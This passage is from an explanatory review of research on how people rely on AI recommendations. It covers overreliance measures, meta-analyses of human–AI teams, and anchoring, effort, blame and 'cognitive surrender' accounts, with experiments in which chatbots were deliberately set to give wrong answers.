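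Even the ideal decision-maker accepts some of the AI's errors. The AI is wrong in 200 of the 1,000 cases, and the ideal decision-maker gives the same wrong answer in 65 of them. In 40 of those, the human had independently made the same mistake. In the other 25, the human was right, but following the AI was still the better bet. An experimenter who counts every accepted error as overreliance would report a rate of 32.5% on the wrong recommendations, although nobody with the same information could have expected to do better.

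### What the framework found in real experiments

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to have relied on it too little. But researchers looking for the source of the loss often find that people accepted wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. The random follower in the table fits both descriptions despite having the right reliance level.

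Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the AI than either did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more. Advising participants to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little unless it also helped them see which answers to doubt.

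In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people again judged hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was consistently better at the task than they were. Guo and colleagues found that even people who judged perfectly when to follow the AI would have scored barely higher than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The two losses can also move in opposite directions. Fogliato and colleagues had participants predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately.

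The benchmark is hard to calculate from real data because it requires knowing how accurate the person and the AI are on each kind of case, and when the cases are texts or detailed profiles, almost every one is unique. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew the observed outcomes in advance, which sets the benchmark too high. In the worked example, someone with that knowledge would choose correctly in every disagreement and score 0.96 instead of 0.90. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation after grouping similar cases, which tends to set the benchmark too low, and their conclusions held.

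The framework allows only two final answers, the person's own and the AI's, so it doesn't cover cases like a doctor settling on a dose between the two. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI's accuracy or their own.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the person's score is above the rational baseline. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any pattern of reliance that achieves this. Their definition suits the tasks they had in mind, where people can detect some of the AI's errors, but it is too strict for other tasks. The radiologist who followed the 95% accurate software on every scan made the best use of it, yet her reliance would not count as appropriate because she only equalled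 its score.

On average, people with AI have not reached complementary performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

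The negative average figure could come from people relying on the AI too much, relying on it too little or following it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, the random follower relies on the AI exactly the right amount and still scores between the human's 0.70 and the AI's 0.80. Someone who follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements relies on it too little and scores 0.73, which is also in that range. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people's initial answers and a benchmark for each task.

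In experiments where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's would give an average score between theirs, so people must have used the advice selectively in the tasks where they were stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate throughout. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. They hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer.

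Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People who were stronger than the AI only had to beat their own unaided score, which they could do if the advice helped them more often than it misled them. But when the AI was stronger, they had to beat its score, and every correct recommendation they rejected lowered their own.

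Results also differed by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so the overall average describes advice-taking better than writing or design. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither task average is a good forecast for a particular workplace.

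Some of the shortfall may also come from how researchers set up the tasks. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and concluded that most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They also cite an objection by Hullman and colleagues that in some such experiments even an ideal decision-maker could not have worked out the correct answer.

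### The same pattern with generative AI

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI, such as classifiers that output a label or a score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), limited to generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Almost none of its studies were in the 2024 analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked the figures from 30 of the papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

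Similarly, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison rests on far less evidence, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers among those experiments, the difference shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which may mean that researchers were less likely to publish small experiments with disappointing results.

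Better models alone are unlikely to close this gap, because they also raise the score that people have to beat. If the AI in the worked example became 95% accurate on both kinds of case, the baseline and the benchmark would both be 0.95. Complementary performance would then be impossible, the ideal reliance level would be 100%, and any shortfall would come from under-reliance. A person could then improve the outcome only by knowing something the AI didn't, or by catching errors that matter more than average accuracy suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues made a similar point in 2024 about medicine and bail decisions, suggesting that it might be worth keeping people involved if doing so prevents rare but very serious mistakes.

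One remedy is to remove the need to judge each recommendation. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This may be because nobody has to weigh one answer against the other. In the worked example, the result is 0.90 if a manager sends the first kind of case to the human and the second to the AI, but the manager has to be able to tell the two kinds apart in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with a division of labour may have differed from the rest in other ways, and that controlled experiments would have to confirm the effect.

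### Advice without a correct answer

Every measure so far needs a correct answer to compare with, but much of the advice people get from chatbots has none. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a chatbot names the right illness but the wrong dose, a doctor may accept the diagnosis and correct the dose, so neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes what she did. If someone asks whether to leave a job or a marriage, there may be no fact that could show the advice was wrong.

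Vardi and Sedoc propose testing whether a recommendation stays the same when the question changes instead. Their method applies to questions with two options, such as which of two job offers to accept. They ask the model the same question several times, then reword it or swap the order of the options. If the recommended option changes, they conclude that there is no basis for relying on the recommendation. If it stays the same, they make the situation more specific by adding details, then try broader or related situations. The more of these changes leave the recommendation the same, the wider the range of circumstances in which they consider it reasonable to rely on.

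They tried the method on 100 such questions. Independent human raters tended to agree with each other more on recommendations that survived more of the tests. The association was positive for all seven models they tested and statistically significant for six. But people can agree on a bad answer, and a model can give the same bad advice however the question is put. The tests also assess only the recommendation, so to judge whether someone relied on it too much, a researcher would still need to know what that person would have decided alone.

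## Why people follow recommendations: anchoring, saved effort, blame and cognitive surrender

When the radiologist changes her answer from "harmless" to "suspicious" after seeing the software's mark, her report doesn't explain why. She may have used the mark as the starting point for her second look and not moved far enough from it. She may have decided that checking it properly wasn't worth the time. She may still believe that the shadow is harmless, but fear having to explain a missed cancer that the software had flagged. Or she may have stopped thinking about the scan once the mark appeared and accepted the software's answer as her own.

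Researchers have proposed each of these possibilities as an explanation for why people follow recommendations. More than one can apply to the same person, but the explanations differ in what should reduce errors and what evidence would support them.

| Account | What the recommendation changes | What should make people follow fewer wrong recommendations | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
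| Anchoring | The answer from which the person starts | More time to adjust, or an answer of one's own first | Even a number that people know to be random pulls their answers towards it |
| Saved effort | The value of working on the problem | Easier checks, or costlier errors | People check less as the AI becomes more accurate, and more as the stakes rise |
| Changed stakes | The cost of being wrong | No extra blame for overriding | People follow a recommendation that they believe is probably wrong |
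| Cognitive surrender | Who does the reasoning | Something that makes people start thinking again | People leave an answer unexamined even when checking is easy and clearly worthwhile |

### Anchoring: starting from the suggested answer

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from it and usually adjust too little. This can happen even when the number is irrelevant to the estimate. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites work by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one experiment, the number came from dice they had rolled themselves.

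A recommendation usually contains information, so it is sensible to move somewhat towards it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models anchoring as giving that information too much weight. Suppose the radiologist's own evidence puts the odds of cancer at 1 to 9, and the software is four times as likely to mark a cancer as a harmless shadow. By Bayes' rule, the mark should multiply the odds of cancer by 4, which makes them 4 to 9, a 31% chance. In the model, an anchored person raises that factor to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, the mark multiplies the odds by 16, and the radiologist believes cancer is 64% likely.

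If people adjust too little from an AI's prediction because adjusting takes time, giving them more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online participants, who predicted whether students would pass a class from facts such as study hours and past failures. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. For 8 of the 36 students, the researchers replaced a correct prediction with the opposite one. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under both time limits.

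The result fits anchoring, but people also know more about a student after 25 seconds than after 10. Timed trials without the AI would have shown how much the extra time improved people's own judgement, but the experiment had none. Participants had also heard that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true during their training. Anyone who believed this should have disagreed only when more than 85% sure of the opposite answer. In the test, the AI's predictions were right 58% of the time, so some of the agreement that looks like bias was a reasonable response to false information.

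The same difficulty arises with experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated them again, this time with an AI's figure shown. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the expert's earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, although they acknowledge that giving independent advice half the weight, the usual benchmark, is generally rational. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so they may simply have been averaging two opinions.

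The experts did make some harmful switches. A tumour share of 25% is the minimum for one kind of genetic test, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's estimate crossed that threshold to the AI's side. In 560 assessments, 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right one and 38 (7%) moved from right to wrong. The paper reports that 7% as the rate of automation bias, but the AI may not have caused all of those switches. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart will sometimes differ, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison. When experts had only 10 seconds, harmful switches were no more frequent, but the estimates after those switches were further from the truth (28 points against 19) and the experts relied more on the AI.

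Anchoring can't fully explain how people respond to a suggested number. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, people moved further towards the same number when they thought it came from an algorithm, so the difference must have come from their beliefs about its source. To measure how much of the movement is due to anchoring, an experimenter could show some participants an AI's estimate and others the same number labelled as random.

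People's anchor also depends on whether they answer before or after they see the recommendation. If they answer first, they anchor on their own answer and should move too little towards the recommendation. That would help explain the egocentric discounting that researchers find in judge-advisor experiments. If they see the recommendation first, they should anchor on it and rely on it too much.

### Saved effort: checking when it is worth the trouble

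A recommendation also lets people avoid working on the problem. In the 1990s, Todd and Benbasat found that people who used computer aids to choose among options tended to adapt their strategy to the aid in ways that saved effort, and did not necessarily use it to analyse the options more thoroughly.

Applied to AI advice, a cost-benefit account says that people check a recommendation when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

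chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that a check would catch the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to total their travel expenses. Checking the total takes 3 minutes and catches every mistake, while a missed mistake takes 60 minutes to fix later. If the chatbot gets 1 total in 10 wrong, checking saves an average of 6 minutes of later work, so it is worth doing. If the chatbot gets only 1 in 50 wrong, checking saves an average of 1.2 minutes and isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is 5%.

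The better chatbot can therefore leave more mistakes in the finished reports. The person checks every total from the worse chatbot, so no errors get through, but stops checking the better one and accepts all its errors, about 2 in every 100 totals. A researcher would record that the person accepted 100% of wrong recommendations. But the change in behaviour was sensible, because the person spends 120 minutes per 100 totals correcting mistakes instead of 300 minutes checking.

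Giving people a way to check an answer is not enough to make them use it if checking seems like too much work. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a language model's answers to scholarly questions into claims and shows the evidence for each one. Its designers found a gap between how much users trusted the answers and how they behaved. They attribute this partly to the effort of comparing claims with sources, which seemed too great for the benefit users expected during a study.

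The saved-effort and anchoring explanations overlap. Rastogi and colleagues build on a model by Lieder and colleagues in which people adjust away from an anchor until the likely gain in accuracy no longer justifies the time, which makes stopping early rational. When answers are numbers, the two explanations suggest different patterns. People who decide whether to check a recommendation will either copy it or work out their own answer, while people who adjust too little will end up somewhere between the recommendation and the answer they would have reached independently. Telling these patterns apart requires each individual's weight of advice, not just the average. On yes-or-no questions, even individual answers look the same under both explanations.

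Some of the older evidence doesn't fit the saved-effort explanation well. In Skitka's cockpit task, students with an aid found the work no easier than students without one and tracked their target no better, so neither measure showed that they were saving effort.

### Changed stakes: when an error against advice costs more

A person can also follow a recommendation without believing it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models someone who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and the advice, but for whom a mistake is worse if it was made against the advice. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation of jail may expect more criticism if the defendant commits a crime than she would have faced without the algorithm.

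In the simplest case, an ordinary error costs 1 and an error made by overriding the recommendation costs 1 + k. Let q be the chance, in the person's own view, that overriding is right. Someone who follows the recommendation is wrong with probability q and expects to lose q. Someone who overrides it is wrong with probability 1 − q and expects to lose (1 − q)(1 + k). Overriding is better when

q > (1 + k) ÷ (2 + k)

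When k is 0, the person overrides whenever they think the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. When k is 1, an error made by overriding counts twice as much as one made by following, so they override only if they are more than 67% sure the recommendation is wrong. The threshold rises to 80% at k = 3 and 90% at k = 8. Changing k doesn't change what the person believes, so someone with k = 1 who is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong will still follow it.

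The model also covers cases where the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. The radiologist who counts a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should order a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If missing a cancer that the software had marked also harms her by as much as another 20 unnecessary biopsies, her threshold on marked scans falls to 1 in 41, or 2.4%. She will then order biopsies for patients with a 3% or 4% chance of cancer, although by her original weighting those biopsies do more harm than good.

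McLaughlin and Spiess use an example to show the harm this can do. A judge and an algorithm each have part of the evidence, in the form of a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The judge sees her own score and the algorithm's recommendation, but not its score. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail when its score is at least 0.5, and both kinds of error count equally. The judge and the algorithm would each be wrong in 25% of cases if they decided alone.

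A judge with no extra penalty (k = 0) should override a jail recommendation when her own score is below 0.25. She is then wrong in 12.5% of the cases where the algorithm recommends jail. At k = 1, she overrides only when her score is below about 0.17. She overrides a third less often, and her error rate in these cases rises to 13.9%. The rise is small because the overrides she gives up were close calls. At k = 8, the error rate is 20.5%. As k increases further, it approaches 25% because she almost always follows the recommendation, regardless of her own evidence.

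The extra penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation may come from an institution, through audits or public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people judge outcomes against the recommendation, an error made by departing from it feels like a loss, even if nobody else finds out. They suggest that designers give recommendations less often when people are reluctant to overrule them, and let the algorithm return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation gives the judge less information, but it also lets her use her own evidence without a penalty.

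This paper is theoretical, and direct evidence for the mechanism is harder to find. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Albright in which algorithmic recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. But a judge who believed the algorithm would also change her decisions. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask people how likely they think the recommendation is to be right. If both kinds of error do equal harm and people still follow advice they think is probably wrong, their beliefs can't be the reason. A researcher could also keep the advice the same but prevent supervisors from seeing who overrode it.

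People can also be blamed for following the machine. If an error made that way carries a penalty of 1 + j, because colleagues will ask why nobody checked, the threshold becomes (1 + k) ÷ (2 + k + j), which returns to one half when j equals k. Students in Skitka's study who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, whereas pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator who felt accountable made fewer. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that the effect of accountability depends on whether people expect to answer for overriding the machine or for failing to check it.

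### Cognitive surrender: the theory and the first experiment

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. Their Tri-System Theory describes several ways people can use it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a defined task and fits the result into their own reasoning, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, a person accepts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny, perhaps after a brief intuition but without deliberating.

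Shaw and Nave argue that cognitive surrender involves more than saving effort. A fluent, confident answer seems authoritative, so the person doesn't feel the doubt or conflict that would normally prompt them to think harder. If this is right, people may fail to check an answer even when checking would be worthwhile, because it doesn't occur to them to check.

Shaw and Nave's experiments used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known example from the test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

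In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) in a window beside each puzzle. Randomly assigned instructions, hidden from participants, made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. That is a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14, though the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.

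The 79.8% figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because people working alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same intuitive answer that the chatbot gave. If the chatbot affected accuracy only on the puzzles where people consulted it, the 14-point overall loss implies a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People who consulted it would then have made roughly two thirds of their errors anyway, assuming they were as good at the puzzles as the group without AI.

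The choice of wrong answers also makes the result harder to interpret. Shaw and Nave define surrender as letting the AI's answer override one's intuition and deliberation. But if a participant first thought of 10 cents and then read a chatbot's argument for 10 cents, the chatbot confirmed their intuition rather than overriding it. The experiment did not record initial answers, so it can't show how many people gave up a correct answer and how many missed a chance to correct a wrong one.

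### Time pressure, rewards and differences between people

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all puzzles but one. On that puzzle, people without a time limit were right 46.9% of the time, compared with 32.6% for people with the limit. If people follow AI to save effort or out of cognitive surrender, those in a hurry should rely on it more. They didn't consult it more often (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%), and they followed its wrong answers about as often as the others (72.3% against 74.6%). This is a weak test, though, because people also had to type their questions to the chatbot within the 30 seconds.

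In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed 92.2% of the correct ones, compared with 87.6% in the other group.

That combination helps to tell the accounts apart. If the rewards had only made people warier of the AI, they would have followed fewer answers of both kinds. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations led people to follow more advice of both kinds without getting better at distinguishing them. In this experiment, people did get better at it, which suggests that they started to check the answers. The saved-effort account predicts this, because a reward makes checking more worthwhile and feedback reveals that the AI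 makes mistakes. The experiment always combined the two, so it can't show which one mattered. Fear of blame probably doesn't explain any of this, since nobody was going to criticise the participants for overruling a chatbot.

Overall accuracy, shown in the table as the percentage of puzzles solved, is less encouraging. The figures without AI in the third experiment come from one puzzle per person.

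| Group | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong | All puzzles with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | about 51 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 |

Rewards and feedback raised accuracy in every condition, but the accuracy gap between people with a right AI and people with a wrong one hardly shrank (from 38 points to 36). Compared with having no AI, a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 19 points among people given rewards and feedback, and by 12 points among the others. The motivated group resisted more wrong answers, but its accuracy fell further because its members were much better at solving the puzzles themselves.

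People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test had lower odds. Those with a higher need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, used the chatbot less in that experiment, but this measure did not reliably predict whether people followed its wrong answers once they had asked. When Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments, people with a higher need for cognition were more likely to override a wrong answer and solve the puzzle.

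These patterns also fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Checking is easier for people who are good at puzzles, less unpleasant for those who enjoy them, and seems less necessary to those who expect the AI to be right. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced how much trust they reported.

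### Is surrender different from offloading and automation bias?

The clearest difference between surrender and offloading is whether the person stays in control. Someone who asks a chatbot to multiply two numbers for their own argument is offloading, but if they ask for the argument's conclusion and copy it, they are surrendering. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the output in such cases as replacing the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

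Delegating tasks to an AI can lead to cognitive surrender. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw describes someone who delegates coding to an AI, sees that it does the job well, and gradually starts to rely on it for questions where it is less accurate. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low specificity, because it isn't tied to the task that justified it.

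The difference between cognitive surrender and offloading is hard to measure. Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a response as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer (73.2% of the time across the experiments) and as offloading if the person overrode the chatbot and was right (19.7%). The remaining 7.1% were failed overrides, in which the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

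These labels are based on people's answers, although the theory is about how people reach them. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle from scratch would count as offloading, even though they had not handed any of the reasoning to the chatbot. The time limit cut the share of "offloading" to 6.2% and raised the share of failed overrides to 13.8%, but this may only mean that people who rejected the wrong answer had too little time to find the right one. When the chatbot was right, people gave the same answer whether they checked its answer carefully or copied it blindly.

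Cognitive surrender closely resembles automation bias. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But Mosier and colleagues' older definition of automation bias, in which automated cues replace vigilance, also describes someone who has stopped thinking. A person who copies a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle, when a line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, has made what automation bias research calls a commission error.

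The term "cognitive surrender" does add to the idea of automation bias. Research on automation bias usually concerns evidence that a person failed to check, such as a gauge, whereas with a chatbot the missing step may be the person's own reasoning. People can also surrender without making an error, because the AI may be right. The term also implies that people come to regard the AI's answer as their own. In support, Shaw and Nave cite their finding that people with AI access were more confident, but people can also be confident in an answer because they trust its source.

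For these reasons, the experiments show that people often adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but they don't show that cognitive surrender is a separate mechanism. A stronger test would record people's initial answers, track what they did after reading the chatbot's reply, and ask them to explain their final answers without the chatbot's help. It would also tell them how often the chatbot was wrong. If people still accepted its answers without checking them, even when checking took seconds and a mistake had serious consequences, saved effort would be a poor explanation.

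### Was it unreasonable to defer?

The participants did not know that the chatbot had instructions to mislead them. They had good reason to expect correct answers, because current AI models solve such puzzles easily. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that the model Jev chose the correct option in all 500 attempts at each of nine puzzles of this kind. Shaw and Nave used a different model, but someone who solves 46% of the puzzles alone and expects a chatbot to be right 95% of the time can reasonably accept its answers.

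In the first experiment, participants with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it. Like Skitka's aided students, they gained more accuracy when the machine was right than they lost when it was wrong. Based on the figures in the table, access would have raised average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ 39.5).

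Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational and can even be optimal when the system is better than the person. Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", but was concerned about what happens to people's own skills over time. The 14-point loss therefore shows how vulnerable people are when a normally reliable source fails, not that they were foolish to use it. The same caution applies to other experiments that plant many errors, including those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the AI was almost always wrong.

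The argument that people deferred too much is stronger where checking took very little effort or where they had already seen the AI fail. It takes a few seconds to show that a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong, although the error is easier to see after someone has pointed out the trap. In the third experiment, the group with feedback could learn that the chatbot made mistakes. But each person could consult it on only six puzzles, and it was wrong on about three of them. If they consulted it as often as people did in the first experiment, they would have seen one or two wrong answers, which isn't much to learn from.

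Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people clearer evidence of how reliable the AI was. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students knew that the model might not always be correct, and they learned the right answer after each discussion. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four discussions.

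The students did learn to resist the consistently wrong model, which persuaded them in 56% of disagreements in the first discussion and 35% in the fourth. But in the fifth, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues had chosen a question for that discussion on which the student was very unsure (average confidence was 21%), whereas the students had felt confident about the earlier questions. Some of them would have changed their minds anyway, and the researchers estimate that chance alone would have produced a success rate of about 40%. Still, after four wrong answers in a row the students had good reason to distrust the model, so this is better evidence of unreasonable deference than anything in the puzzle experiments.

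Without feedback, participants could not work out whether a model was reliable, even after several conversations with it. Across the experiments that didn't reveal the right answers, a consistently wrong model persuaded participants 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the results of career or diet advice may take years to appear and have many other causes.

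## Confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Most of the experiments so far required people to give an answer, but outside the laboratory they can often decline. A radiologist, for example, can report a shadow as indeterminate and ask for another scan in three months. People judging a case also have to decide whether they know enough to judge it, and an AI recommendation can change that decision as well as their answer.

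### A threshold for answering

A widely used account of this decision comes from memory research, in Koriat and Goldsmith's (1996) *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. A person first finds their best candidate answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. They then give the answer only if that estimate meets a threshold.

The best threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer brings a gain, a wrong one brings a loss and declining brings neither, answering is worthwhile when

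chance of being right > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. When the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the account on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost some students one shekel and others ten. For each student, the researchers found the confidence level that best separated the answers given from the answers withheld. This threshold averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one, and the thresholds accounted for 92% of the students' decisions. Students facing the larger penalty were stricter, but the difference was smaller than the one the formula gives.

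Skipping questions made the remaining answers more reliable. When students had to write an answer to every question, 47% of their answers were right. When they could skip questions and the penalty was small, 76% of the answers they gave were right. But they also withheld some right answers, so they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly.

This works only if people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as what the capital of Australia is, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students used similar thresholds for both kinds (68% and 63%). The option to skip raised the share of right answers from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones, because there the students' confidence was a poor guide to whether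 they were right.

An AI's answer could therefore make someone stop saying "I don't know" either by raising their confidence above the threshold or by lowering the threshold, which is their own standard of evidence.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could decline any question, and the researchers counted "I don't know", blank responses and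 random typing as declining.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the model. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b, which had 310 new participants, the researchers instead showed anyone who asked for advice one of three answers the model had given in Study 1a. Participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

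Study 2 added payment and a confidence rating. Half of its 812 participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. All participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Study 3 (843 participants) dropped the confidence rating, in case it had encouraged people to guess, and reminded the paid participants of the rules at every question. Study 4 (853 participants) repeated Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

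The table shows percentages of all the questions.

| Study | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

In every experiment, people with AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for the advice. They answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 2, average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Shaw and Nave had also found that people with AI access were more confident.

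Press coverage combined the largest of these effects. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool three later studies, and the confidence figures come from Study 2, where the share of questions participants declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%.

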